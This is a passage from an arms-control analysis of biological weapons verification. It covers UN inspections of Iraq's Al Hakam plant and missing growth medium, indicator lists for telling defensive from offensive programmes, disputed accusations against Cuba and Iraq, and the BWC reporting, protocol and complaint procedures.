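| Feature | Innocent explanation | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Air defences and bunker-style buildings | Iraq had just fought Iran for eight years | Few governments would defend an animal-feed plant so heavily |
| Remote site with widely spaced buildings | Safety, or room to expand | Iraq later admitted copying the layout from its main chemical weapons site |
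| Fine air filters for the animal house | They stopped animal diseases from spreading | Animals kept only for feeding would not need them |
| Great secrecy during construction | Iraq feared foreign export controls | Iraq could produce no public announcement of what it called one of the world's largest plants of its kind |
| Large fermenters, the vessels in which microbes grow | Protein and vaccine makers both need them | Iraq had moved some of them from a veterinary vaccine laboratory |

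Iraq's secrecy was the hardest feature to explain away. It had falsified a document for a fermenter it was buying, naming a different site and organisation as the user. A company worried about export controls might do that, but Iraq could easily have given inspectors that explanation when they examined the machine.

Al Hakam had very little of the equipment that normally protects workers from dangerous microbes, which suggested that it was not a weapons plant, because many inspectors assumed that nobody would grow pathogens without such protection. In April 1994 a team of 21 visited 30 sites, and its internal report concluded that Al Hakam could not be used for weapons because it lacked proper containment. The report also cleared three vaccine plants and concluded that the Commission now knew everything about Iraqi biology apart from technical details. These conclusions angered some of the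 team's members and the Commission's weapons analysts, according to Tim Trevan, a former Commission official whose account Guthrie and Robinson (2007) summarise in *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare*.

The critics were right, and Iraq later explained that it had accepted a moderate risk of contaminating the air. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) traces the mistake to the inspectors' expertise, because they were weapons specialists who judged the plant by the manufacturing standards they knew. Tucker criticised the same mirror-imaging in American threat assessments.

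UNMOVIC concluded from Al Hakam that an inspection team should include someone who knows the industry a site is said to belong to. An expert in single-cell protein could have judged, without needing to find any spores, whether the design, staff and budget made sense for a feed business.

### The missing growth medium

The best evidence against Iraq's account came from its purchases of growth medium, a nutrient mixture that laboratories use to grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts of it to identify infections. Iraq bought its medium through an import office at the Ministry of Trade. An Iraqi directive of January 1986 had described this office as the "civilian cover" for the research centre that later ran the weapons programme.

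The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* of April 1995 reports that Iraq imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988, supposedly for hospital diagnosis. Iraq declared that all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left about 17 tonnes missing.

| | Amount | Years of hospital use, at 200 kg a year |
|---|---|---|
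| Imported in 1988 | 39,000 kg | 195 |
| Found in storage | 22,000 kg | 110 |
| Missing | 17,000 kg | 85 |

The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four to five years. The hospitals could have used at most one tonne in that time, less than 3 per cent of the purchase, even if they had used no other medium.

Iraq answered that the size of the order was a one-off mistake. It said that officials had sent the missing 17 tonnes of medium to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the records, after the Gulf War. This was possible, since there had been serious uprisings in several provinces. But it could be true only if none of the medium had gone to hospitals in places without riots, such as Baghdad. And no one had resupplied the looted hospitals, although Iraq had tonnes of the same product in storage.

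Other details cast just as much doubt on Iraq's explanation. The medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, while hospitals normally receive packages of a kilogram or less because it spoils quickly once opened. The order left out the types that hospitals use most. The Health Ministry had meanwhile continued its usual small purchases, and bought a few kilograms of two types only months after the import office had acquired more than two tonnes of them. Iraq also made further large purchases in 1989 and 1990, which are hard to reconcile with a single mistake. Iraq produced documents to show that the Health Ministry had received the medium, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

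The declared military research could not explain the gap either. It involved ten people and produced ten papers, which would not have required tonnes of growth medium, and Iraq did not claim that the researchers had used it.

Some later accounts give different totals. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which summarises a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, gives 42 tonnes imported before 1991, with 22 found and 20 missing. The extra three tonnes were probably bought in other years, since the April 1995 figures cover only 1988.

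A material balance like this one can show that a declared use is false, but not what the missing material became. In April 1995, the Special Commission therefore concluded only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the supplies for weapons and used part of them.

A government that knows what inspectors are counting can also adjust its figures. The Commission strongly suspected that Iraq, when drafting its new declaration in July 1995, had altered its figures for agent production and medium consumption to hide the missing tonnes. Iraq had done something similar with missiles, claiming to have destroyed 89 when it had destroyed 83, to hide that it was making its own engines. The Commission never completed a biological balance. Its last major report, circulated with Türk and van Walsum's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives*, explains that neither side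 of the calculation had a firm basis.

### A case made of fragments

Inspectors built their case from many pieces of evidence, of which the growth medium was the strongest. In autumn 1994 the Special Commission reviewed everything it had on Iraq's biological activities and tried to match equipment and growth medium to declared uses. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, the review reinforced the suspicion that Al Hakam was a weapons plant and that other sites were involved.

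Much of the new evidence came from foreign companies that had sold goods to Iraq. One supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order particularly dangerous strains of anthrax, which Iraq denied. When the Commission produced evidence that Iraq had bought four filling machines, Iraqi officials said the machines were for a pesticide project at Salman Pak, which they had never declared. They also said bombing had destroyed the machines, but they had earlier said that staff moved all the equipment out before the bombing began and that none was lost.

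Any one of these answers might have been an honest mistake, since war had damaged buildings and scattered records. Together they were much harder to believe, because Iraq had to keep changing one answer to defend another. Some suspicions still proved unfounded. For example, the Commission worried that Iraq had used drying equipment to make powdered agents, but inspectors never found evidence that it had.

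Bargaining also contributed to Iraq's admission of 1 July. Iraq wanted the Security Council to lift sanctions. In June, the United Nations (1995) reported that Iraq had offered to settle the biological questions, but only after the Commission agreed that all other areas were closed. Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz said the positive parts of that report had persuaded his government to address the biological programme. UNMOVIC gives more weight to pressure from the inspectors, including their work on the growth medium. The two explanations are compatible, because Iraq would have had little to bargain with if the inspectors had accepted its earlier account.

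### Approval for defensive work

Unlike other BWC parties, which judge their own defensive projects, Iraq had to obtain UN approval even for defensive biological work by its military.

The UN applied a similar rule to chemicals. Under its *Plan for future ongoing monitoring and verification of Iraq's compliance* (1995), Iraq could have sarin, VX, ricin or saxitoxin only through a procedure for special exceptions. The Security Council had approved the original plan in October 1991 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which made it binding on Iraq.

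Requiring prior approval lets inspectors establish a breach without proving intent, as does the CWC's rule against making nerve agent for defence at undeclared sites. It does not help them find a hidden laboratory, however, and Iraq was concealing its past programme throughout the first four years of the plan. Few governments would accept such a rule unless they had just lost a war, because it gives outsiders a veto over their defence.

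Monitoring also required a lot of work and money. By October 1995 it covered 79 biological sites, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, and the biological team had made more than 150 visits in six months. The Commission expected its operations in all weapons areas to have cost $100 million by the end of that year, not counting the staff and equipment that governments had lent.

### What the inspectors would have missed

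Without import records and suppliers' help, the Commission's only evidence would have been a strange-looking factory and Iraq's unconvincing claim that the plant made animal feed. Tips from intelligence agencies would not have made up for this, because none of the facilities inspectors visited on such tips turned out to belong to the programme, and governments did not name Al Hakam among the sites they suspected.

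Repeated access mattered because samples from the first visit tested negative. Without further visits, Iraq could have cited that result as proof of innocence. Return visits also let inspectors find and count the 22 tonnes of unused medium, a figure they needed to calculate how much was missing.

Iraq admitted making the agents five weeks before Hussein Kamel defected, although his defection is often treated as the event that exposed the programme. The defection led to the disclosure that Iraq had also filled weapons with the agents and used two more civilian sites. One was the foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dawrah, where Iraq had made botulinum toxin for about two months. Inspectors had visited the plant from 1991 onwards and considered it legitimate because Iraq had barely altered it.

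Iraq made its admission on 17 August, before Rolf Ekéus, the Commission's chairman, met General Hussein Kamel in Jordan. Officials presumably expected the general to talk, and they blamed him for hiding the information from the rest of the government. On 20 August they directed Ekéus to a farm that they said belonged to the general, where boxes in a locked chicken house held more than half a million pages of documents. Most concerned nuclear work, but some covered the biological programme.

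The inspectors had already handled evidence of biological weapons without recognising it. In October 1991 chemical weapons inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs that Iraq had made for biological agents. Some had black stripes and a different internal coating, but Iraq had described the bombs as chemical munitions and the inspectors accepted this. In 1992 other inspectors counted pieces of destroyed warheads, which they also took to be chemical. Inspectors sampled the fragments only after Iraq's admission in 1995, and found traces of anthrax DNA.

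Even with this help, the account remained incomplete. A former member of the programme later told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, that some of the "lost" medium had gone into anthrax that Iraq never declared. UNMOVIC thought it virtually impossible to account for every culture grown from an opened vial. It found no evidence that Iraq had resumed the programme after 1991, but gaps like these contributed to mistaken claims before the 2003 war.

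## Telling a protective programme from a weapons programme

Outsiders judging a foreign biological programme rarely have evidence as good as Iraq's import records. They may see buildings, equipment, publications and a few rooms on a guided visit, and have to infer the work's purpose from these. According to *The Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (Zanders 2000), they can be certain only when a country declares a programme, physical evidence such as a factory or casualties comes to light, or international inspectors visit. In all other cases they have to work with probabilities.

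### One experiment or the whole programme

Milton Leitenberg concludes in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a single experiment is offensive or defensive, but can learn much more from the programme around it. Weapons scientists and doctors often use the same techniques. Soviet weapons scientists, for example, worked on microbes that would make a victim's immune system attack the nerves, and multiple sclerosis researchers provoke a similar condition in animals to try to reverse it. The toxin ricin has been used in experimental cancer treatments. The disputed vaccine project at Vector is another example of this overlap.

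Evidence about a whole programme can also mislead. The features Leitenberg found most suggestive of a weapons programme included secret projects, large aerosol chambers and continued production of dry anthrax, but all of them came from the American programme, which was mostly defensive.

### What the indicator lists measure

Governments have tried to turn this judgement into checklists. In 1993 the US Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center listed about 40 differences between a biological weapons facility and a legitimate one, covering funding, staff, buildings, security, technical work, safety and the flow of materials. That year Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service published 12 signs of a national weapons programme, including special training for troops, secret biomedical facilities, vaccine stocks beyond peacetime needs and unusual outbreaks of disease.

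The Russian list closely fits the Soviet programme, and even the outbreak at Sverdlovsk would have counted as a sign. Leitenberg calls the list "superindicative" because it describes a very large programme with every possible feature. A small programme such as Project Coast would have shown far fewer of the signs. The Russian list also treats any fermenter of more than 50 litres as suspicious, whereas the American threshold is 500 litres. The lower threshold would flag more small weapons programmes, but also many more honest vaccine makers.

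The American list has a different weakness. Leitenberg thinks it distinguishes a weapons plant from a drug company reasonably well, but someone judging a claim to the protective exemption has to distinguish a weapons laboratory from a defence laboratory. The list's signs of a weapons facility include military funding, dangerous strains, filtered exhaust air, aerosol test chambers and a lack of commercial products, all of which a legitimate defence laboratory may also have.

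High containment is an especially poor indicator of a weapons programme. In 1986 Raymond Zilinskas suggested that checking a country's highest-containment laboratories was probably the best single way to show that it had no weapons work. Iraq would have passed that check because it had no such laboratory. The countries with offensive programmes in the Second World War did not have one either. Inspectors at Al Hakam made a similar mistake when they took weak containment as evidence of innocence.

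In *Good Bugs, Bad Bugs*, a later American paper, Moodie, Loeb and colleagues (2008) propose eight indicators for assessing countries rather than buildings, including known chemical or nuclear weapons programmes, the number of high-containment laboratories and a mismatch between trained scientists and available jobs. They intend these to prompt closer scrutiny and do not expect a "smoking gun". They also acknowledge that nearly every country now has some capability in biotechnology and biological defence, which makes a hidden programme harder to pick out.

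One way to look for a weapons programme is to compare a country's scientific publications with its number of scientists, since missing papers might indicate secret work. The Swedish defence research agency (FOI, 2003) studied Iran's publications and found that papers on pathogens and toxins clearly increased between 1992 and 1998, partly because the government was promoting biotechnology. Papers on specific weapons agents remained few, which could mean that Iranian scientists had little interest in those agents or that they were not publishing their results. FOI concluded that open sources cannot show unambiguously whether a state has an offensive programme.

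### Signs at each stage

The indicators are more useful when sorted by stage of work.

| Stage | Typical signs | Does an honest defence laboratory share them? |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Dangerous strains, high containment, studies of how microbes cause disease | Nearly all of them |
| Development | Agents in the form an attacker would use, dispersal devices | Sometimes the first, for vaccine tests; the second is much harder to justify |
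| Testing | Aerosol chambers, animal experiments, outdoor test grids | The chambers and animals, but rarely outdoor tests with live agents |
| Production | Large fermenters, bulk storage, materials that do not match declared output | Vaccine makers may share the first two, but the third needs an explanation |
| Filling | Machines for filling munitions, buildings for handling explosives | No |

The signs become clearer at each stage, but the danger also grows. An assessor who waits for a filling line will make few false accusations but may be years too late. Some specialists with long experience of these programmes told Leitenberg that the first signs appear during development.

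Production can still be ambiguous, because a factory making a killed vaccine looks much like a weapons plant from the outside. The best clue is the volume produced, since an army would need far more than a vaccine maker.

In *Biological weapons and potential indicators of offensive biological weapon activities*, Roffey, a Swedish specialist who served as a UN inspector in Iraq, argues that each indicator counts only in combination with others. Roffey also finds that every example of sensitive research discussed in the chapter could be justified as defensive.

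### Accusations on weak evidence

Charles Piller and Keith Yamamoto reviewed Pentagon projects from the 1980s, relying mainly on evidence from the research stage. Of the 86 projects they picked out as most offensive, they thought 51 could lead to new agents but only five could help deliver an agent through the air. Most of their suspicions therefore concerned work that offensive and defensive programmes share. Their sample was also incomplete, because they could not obtain summaries for several lines of research.

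The Sunshine Project could probably have avoided its mistake about the German military laboratory by asking where the resistant strain came from. The group also argued that all vaccine work has offensive uses and that keeping samples of dangerous organisms amounts to stockpiling them. Those arguments would apply to almost every biological defence laboratory in the world. The group later said that an aggressive intention by the German armed forces could "surely be excluded", but still wanted their vaccine development to stop.

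Leitenberg defends the German laboratory partly by pointing out that the strain came from a Swedish laboratory, which nobody would suspect of offensive work. This is a fair point about Sweden, but it relies on reputation. The same strain from an Iranian laboratory would surely have caused more alarm.

In May 2002 John Bolton, a senior US State Department official, said that Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort", but he offered no evidence. Carl Ford, the department's intelligence chief, explained that a "program" would have meant something much more substantial than an "effort". In 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency had found only that Cuba's scientific facilities and expertise could support offensive work, according to NTI. Leitenberg replies that if this capability justified an accusation, the United States would have to accuse every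 country in Europe.

Fidel Castro answered that Cuba's institutes were open to visitors. In October 2002 a group organised by the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research organisation, spent three days visiting nine Cuban sites. It saw only five of the 11 relevant institutes that Cuba had named in its BWC papers, and two of the four with high-containment laboratories. The visitors did not claim to be inspecting the sites, and such a tour could not establish whether Cuba had a weapons programme.

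Bolton repeated the charge in March 2004 but admitted that the intelligence was "problematic". A new assessment that year found it unclear whether Cuba had an active offensive effort. Arms Control Wonk's *New Assessment of Cuban BW Effort* interpreted this as "No program, no effort, nothing", which overstates the assessment, because an unproven charge may still be true. According to the Arms Control Association, American policymakers stood by the accusation in a 2005 compliance report even though the intelligence agencies unanimously considered the matter unclear. NTI's later country profile describes Cuba as not known to have a biological weapons programme.

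### The trailers in Iraq

In April and May 2003, Kurdish and American forces in northern Iraq found two trailers fitted with tanks, pipes and compressors. *Iraqi Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Plants* (2003), a joint paper by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the trailers the strongest evidence yet of a hidden Iraqi biological weapons programme. The analysts relied mainly on a chemical engineer who claimed to have managed a similar plant and who recognised the equipment in photographs. Three other sources supported parts of his account.

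The analysts explained away everything that did not fit their theory, so hardly any result could have counted against it. They attributed differences between the trailers and the engineer's description to design improvements. When Iraqi officials said the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons, the analysts called this a plausible cover story. The first samples contained none of the five agents they tested for, nor any growth medium for those agents. The analysts said they had expected this because they suspected Iraq had decontaminated the equipment.

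The Jefferson Project's *Technical Engineering Exploitation Report of Iraqi Suspect BW-Associated Trailers* (2003) describes an inspection of the trailers by nine technical experts on 25 and 26 May. (The project shares its name with the Pentagon's earlier anthrax plan.) The experts found no effective way to sterilise the system or stir a culture. A day of growth would have filled about 160 gas cylinders, and staff would have had to change a rack of five every 45 minutes. The experts concluded that the trailers, as configured, could not serve as a mobile biological production system. The design suggested a chemical reaction that produced a gas, possibly hydrogen, although making hydrogen in it would have carried a serious risk of explosion.

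The experts also responded to the argument that microbes might grow in the tank by pointing out that fermentation could happen in "virtually any empty vessel". That microbes could grow in this tank is therefore very weak evidence of its purpose.

The Iraq Survey Group (2004) later described the chemical engineer's reliability as "highly questionable" and judged that the trailers were almost certainly built to generate hydrogen. The CIA had treated the trailers' match with the engineer's account as confirmation, but the account needed checking.

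Such mistakes also make later accusations, including true ones, less believable. Cirincione (2003) warned that foreign officials might now look for other explanations before trusting an American assessment.

### A judgement from the layout of rooms

In 1993 a very experienced American member of a joint US-British team judged a Russian research institute on even less evidence. The team had already visited three sites that the Soviet Union had kept ready for wartime production. The institute, the fourth site, had test chambers but no large production plant, storage bunkers or filling lines. The team saw two floors of one building, of the several dozen in the complex. The American concluded from the sequence of laboratories that they belonged to an offensive programme.

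The judgement may well have been right, and Leitenberg, who reports the episode, does not dispute it. But another government would find it hard to check a veteran's reading of a floor plan. The visitor also knew that Russia had admitted the Soviet violation the year before, which must have made the layout look more sinister.

### What a positive test is worth

A sign's value depends on how common illicit laboratories are among those the judge examines. The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how many such laboratories exist.

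Suppose that two of 100 laboratories are doing illicit work, and that a test flags 90 per cent of illicit laboratories and 10 per cent of honest ones. On average, it will flag 1.8 illicit laboratories and 9.8 honest ones, so about five of every six laboratories it flags will be honest.

Now suppose that the judge applies a second test with the same accuracy to the flagged laboratories.

| Group | Illicit | Honest | Share that is illicit |
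|---|---|---|---|
| All laboratories | 2 | 98 | 2% |
| Flagged by the first test | 1.8 | 9.8 | 16% |
| Flagged by both tests | 1.62 | 0.98 | 62% |

The second test helps a great deal, but more than a third of the laboratories that fail both are still honest. Requiring two positive results also raises the share of illicit laboratories missed from 10 to 19 per cent.

The 62 per cent figure assumes that the tests are independent, so an honest laboratory that fails the first is no more likely than any other honest laboratory to fail the second. Many published indicators would not be independent. An honest defence laboratory that handles dangerous organisms will probably have high containment, filtered air and tight security, all because of those organisms. If half of the honest laboratories that failed the first test also failed the second, only about 25 per cent of the laboratories failing both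 would be illicit. If the second test merely repeated the first source's claim, the figure would stay at 16 per cent.

The starting proportion of illicit laboratories matters just as much. If 50 of the 100 laboratories were illicit, a single positive test would be right 90 per cent of the time. A similar proportion might be reasonable for institutes inherited from a known weapons programme, so the visitor to Russia could rely on weaker evidence than a visitor to Cuba could.

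This arithmetic partly answers the complaint that Leitenberg's method is circular. An assessor may start from what is known about a country, but must not count that knowledge again by treating every ambiguous room as fresh confirmation. Politics can also distort the starting point. The encyclopedia entry *Biological weapons* notes that a state is more likely to call a country a proliferator if the two are on bad terms than if they are friendly.

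A 16 per cent chance is a good reason to ask questions or request a visit, but a poor basis for a public accusation. The UN inspectors in Iraq had a stronger case because their evidence came from separate sources. Richard Spertzel, their chief biological inspector, said only a weapons programme could explain all the pieces of evidence together.

### Where to draw the line

Anyone judging a programme would still like a single feature that separates protective programmes from weapons programmes. Christian Enemark describes the area between permitted and prohibited work as grey and wide in *United States Biodefense, International Law, and the Problem of Intent*. Five features are the main candidates for distinguishing the two.

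People inside these programmes mention secrecy most often as a sign of a weapons programme. Several people with long experience of British, American, Swedish and Russian defence work told Leitenberg that the key was being able to show any foreign visitor the site and explain the work. But the Soviet Union's genuine defensive programme, Problem 5, was top secret, and an honest government may need to hide gaps in its defences. Openness can also be dangerous. Until 2002 a US government agency sold declassified reports from the old American weapons programme, some with production details, to foreign and domestic buyers. Leitenberg thinks the reports would certainly help another country's weapons programme.

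The case against military or intelligence control rests on history. Intelligence agencies ran the early Soviet programme and started Iraq's, and the CIA kept toxins against a president's orders. In 1994 Leitenberg proposed that military and security agencies give up both management and funding of former Soviet weapons institutes. That makes sense when converting a weapons laboratory, but it would be a poor test of whether a laboratory is defensive, since defence ministries run most legitimate programmes. Civilian control is weak evidence of a protective purpose too, because Biopreparat, part of the Soviet weapons programme, was nominally civilian. In 1989 the American congressman Wayne Owens proposed moving the medical side of biological defence to the civilian National Institutes of Health. This never happened, and by 2003 there was an argument for the opposite transfer on security grounds.

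A quantity test has the advantage that inspectors can measure how much agent a state holds. One specialist suggested that finding 50 or 100 pounds of agent would certainly indicate an offensive programme. That seems right for a live agent with no vaccine production to explain it, but finding less would not prove that a programme is protective. Roodeplaat's poisons were meant for individuals, and newer technology may let a state do without the large stockpiles that earlier programmes kept. The test also cannot identify a weapons programme before the state has made the agent.

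Joining an agent to a delivery device is the clearest legal line, because the second paragraph of Article I has no protective exemption. The Pentagon described its own programme in similar terms in 1989, when it stated that its biological defence work did not include developing "any weapons, even defensive ones", according to the Acronym Institute. The CIA began building its bomblet in 1997. Defence planners object that they may need to test a copy of an enemy's device. The greater difficulty for anyone judging a programme is that this step comes late, since a state could do years of weapons research before it put an agent near a device. A poisoner may also not need a munition.

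A mismatch between inputs and declared output can appear earlier, and the judge can assess it without determining anyone's intent. The American list of 1993 included this sign, and it produced the best evidence against Iraq. An honest defence laboratory normally has high containment and military funding, but not such a mismatch. Still, honest laboratories waste materials and lose records, and the materials a small weapons project uses could fall within the normal margin of error. A research laboratory may have no product to compare with its purchases, so the judge needs to know roughly what each declared project should have used.

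## Declaring work, admitting inspectors and answering accusations

A government can make its defence work easier to judge by describing it before anyone asks. BWC parties have exchanged annual reports for this purpose since 1987, but no inspector checks them. The parties have argued ever since about whether to add such checks.

### What the annual reports ask

The reports, formally called confidence-building measures, consist of six forms due on 15 April each year. They cover research laboratories and defence programmes, disease outbreaks, publication of research, national laws, past programmes and vaccine factories.

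The defence form covers the aims, funding and main lines of research of a government's programme, and the share of work that outside contractors do. For each defence facility, it covers laboratory space, staff, publications and the organisms and toxins studied. It does not cover how much of each organism the facility holds, although Article I limits quantities as well as types. Readers therefore cannot compare a laboratory's stocks with its declared projects.

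The form on past programmes covers offensive and defensive work since 1946. Russia used it in 1992 to acknowledge the Soviet offensive programme, but American and British officials thought the account seriously incomplete.

A state can leave a facility off the defence form without breaking the rules. States give details only of sites that devote a "substantial proportion" of their resources to the defence programme, and the form does not define "substantial". A university laboratory that does a little military research each year may appear only as part of a total for contractors. It may also be missing from the form on research laboratories, which mainly covers those with the highest containment. The threshold spares small countries a lot of paperwork, but it also makes a programme spread across many ordinary laboratories look smaller in the declarations than one housed in a single institute.

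The BWC's Implementation Support Unit received a record 113 reports in 2024. By 12 September 2025 it had received that year's reports from 108 states, or 57 per cent of the parties, according to its background paper for a UN conference on the Middle East (2025). In August the unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, had told delegates that only 67 states had met the April deadline and that 35 parties had never reported, down from 62 in 2020, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). About 35 per cent of the 102 reports received by the time he spoke, or roughly 36, were public, so fewer than one party in five had published that year's report.

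Few officials seem to read the reports. Feakes described a survey of about 60 people at a 2024 workshop for the national officials who handle BWC business. About four of them (7 per cent) regularly looked at other countries' reports, while 59 per cent hardly ever or never did. The sample was not representative, but officials who travel to Geneva for a workshop on the treaty probably read the reports more than their colleagues do. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also lists a lack of analysis among the system's weaknesses, along with low participation, restricted access and doubts about accuracy.

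Feakes also reminded delegates that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". The Soviet declaration of 1987 named real defensive institutes but left out the weapons programme, which showed how little an unchecked report proves. Some governments now want to make reporting compulsory and publish more of the results. According to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025), Bhutan replied that small states mostly lack the staff and money to report, not the willingness. Longer forms might therefore bring in fewer reports.

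### The American, British and Russian visits

After Vladimir Pasechnik defected, American and British pressure on Moscow led to an exchange of visits. A joint American-British team toured Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, and a Soviet team went to American sites that December. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* records that Soviet officials denied every violation during the visits to their own sites. After the return visits, they accused the United States of continuing offensive work.

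The September 1992 agreement went much further, because Russia had by then admitted the Soviet violation. It allowed visits to non-military biological sites in Russia at any time, with sampling and interviews. Russian teams would then make similar visits in the United States and Britain. The three countries would open their military sites to each other only after these visits.

Reciprocity made the agreement easier for Russia to accept, but it treated a state that had just confessed to an enormous weapons programme the same as the two states that had caught it. In early 1994 Russian visitors went to several American and British sites, including a Pfizer plant in Indiana that the US Army had built during the Second World War to produce biological weapons. Pfizer therefore had to answer for a wartime programme it had not run. Every restriction on the Russian visitors also gave Russia a reason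 to restrict visits in return.

The three governments never agreed on terms for visiting military sites, and the process ended in 1996 without a finding on whether Russia was complying. NTI also blames problems during the visits, competing political priorities and doubts about Russian openness. It says many of the officers who had led the Soviet programme took control of Russia's biological defence programme and of the commission responsible for dismantling the weapons programme.

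Visitors saw the civilian half of the programme, where a cover story about vaccines or animal health was most plausible. The Defence Ministry, which had held the stockpile and planned to use the weapons, kept its institutes closed, so outsiders still do not know what happened to the strains, records and equipment there.

The US State Department has stated in its compliance reports since 2021 that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme in violation of the BWC. It says the same of North Korea, and has raised concerns about research in China and Iran that could be used for weapons. Russia says it has no stockpile and does no illegal work. The public US reports give little of the evidence behind these judgements, so other governments have to decide how far to trust the intelligence. Some will hesitate because of earlier US claims about a Cuban "effort" and the Iraqi trailers.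 The case against Russia starts from a much stronger position, though, because Russia admitted the earlier programme and has never let outsiders see the institutes that were central to it.

### The draft protocol of 2001

While the three-country process was failing, the BWC's parties were negotiating inspections that would apply to all of them. *Strengthening the BWC and Criminalizing Biological Weapons Under International Law* (Meselson, 1997) describes the draft about halfway through the talks. States would have had to declare their biological defence programmes and associated facilities, as well as vaccine plants, high-containment laboratories, sites working with listed agents and sites with chambers for testing microbes in the air. The requirement to declare sites with test chambers would probably have covered the chambers that the United States left out of its annual reports.

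The draft provided for three kinds of visit:

- random visits to declared sites, which implied no suspicion
- visits to clear up gaps or ambiguities in a declaration
- investigations of a suspected violation, either at a facility or in the field after an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak

Investigators could interview staff, identify key equipment, audit records, take samples and examine medical evidence. They would work under "managed access", which lets a host cover sensitive items or limit entry to some rooms if it finds another way to answer the investigators' question.

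Britain and several other governments held practice visits during the 1990s at drug plants, research laboratories and defence sites. They generally reported that hosts could protect their secrets and still show enough for visitors to check a declaration. The trials showed less about whether visits would catch cheats, because the hosts had no violations to hide.

In March 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text. It kept declarations, visits and investigations but weakened some of them. Governments would have declared their defence programmes but could have left out smaller facilities, and they would have had wide discretion over what they showed visitors during random visits.

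On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the protocol's text and said that further drafting could not fix it. He argued that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter a state that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The United States also worried that other parties would use the protocol to attack export controls.

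Supporters of the protocol replied that it was meant to make cheating harder and riskier, and that nobody had expected it to prove a state innocent. A cheating government would have to invent a consistent false declaration and defend it to visitors who might arrive at random. Supporters also pointed to the CWC, under which inspectors were already visiting chemical companies without revealing the companies' secrets. Some complained that American negotiators had helped weaken the visits and then rejected the text for being weak.

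The United States was right that a short, managed visit would rarely expose a weapons programme. Inspectors touring the Soviet institute at Volgograd, for instance, could have found a defensive reason for every culture. But Mahley's standard was too demanding. Inspectors in Iraq made progress by comparing official statements with each other and with what they found on site, which required declarations and repeated access. The 2001 text would have provided weak versions of both. However, the inspectors in Iraq also had import records and surprise visits on a scale that the protocol did not offer, so their success does not show that the protocol would have worked.

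The argument over random visits had started years earlier. According to Meselson, some companies wanted only short-notice inspections based on strong evidence of a violation, because they thought the controversy and lost secrets from other visits would outweigh the benefit. Others answered that inspectors need regular practice, and that even a small chance of an unexpected visit has some deterrent effect. They also thought a routine visit could clear up a question without anyone making an accusation.

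The negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal stopped the talks. Several delegations had wanted to continue without the United States, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025).

### How the treaty handles an accusation

The Biological Weapons Convention has two procedures for handling suspected violations, consultations under Article V and a complaint to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Review conferences later expanded the consultations to include a formal meeting open to all parties. The parties also promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council begins.

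Cuba was the first to request a formal meeting under Article V. It said that an American crop-spraying aircraft had released something over the island in October 1996, and that *Thrips palmi*, an insect that destroys vegetables and other crops, had appeared in the area soon afterwards. The United States answered that the aircraft was flying to Colombia for drug eradication work and that the pilot had released smoke so that a Cuban airliner could see the aircraft.

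The parties met in Geneva in August 1997 under a British chairman and invited governments to comment on the evidence. The chairman reported that December that they had not been able to reach a definite conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and time had passed. Some governments that studied the papers saw no link between the flight and the insects. But the treaty had no investigators to send, so Cuba could keep repeating the charge and the United States never received a formal finding in its favour.

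Russia's complaint of 2022 tested both procedures. After invading Ukraine that February, Russia alleged that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The Pentagon had helped to pay for these public health and veterinary laboratories, which detect dangerous diseases. Its support came through the Biological Threat Reduction Program, which grew out of efforts to secure former Soviet weapons sites. The United States and Ukraine said all the work was peaceful.

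A formal meeting in September 2022 ended without agreement. Russia then invoked Article VI, which no party had formally used before, and asked the Security Council to set up a commission of inquiry. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. UN disarmament officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine but had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate.

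The Russian case was weak because most of what Russia presented, such as pathogen collections, research on local animal diseases and Pentagon funding, can be found at peaceful laboratories as well as weapons laboratories. But although the protective exemption makes such work lawful, it gives laboratories no way to prove that their purpose is peaceful. If an honest government opens its files, an accuser can reply that the incriminating ones are missing. The exemption therefore leaves honest programmes open to accusation, as well as giving dishonest ones an excuse.

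Awkwardly, three governments that normally favour stronger enforcement of the BWC voted against an inquiry. They had a fair reason, because Russia would have used an inquiry to make its charge look respectable while fighting a war against the accused. But a standing inspectorate could have visited the laboratories without the Council endorsing any accusation. Meselson warned in 1997 that binding rules might expose states to "frivolous or malicious disputes", so an inspectorate would need some way to screen complaints.

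### The talks of 2025 and 2026

The review conference that created the parties' current working group hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. The group did not finish, and delegates had agreed on about half of the draft report when its December 2025 session closed. The annual meeting of parties that followed opened and closed on the same day after procedural objections from Russia, as CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) describes.

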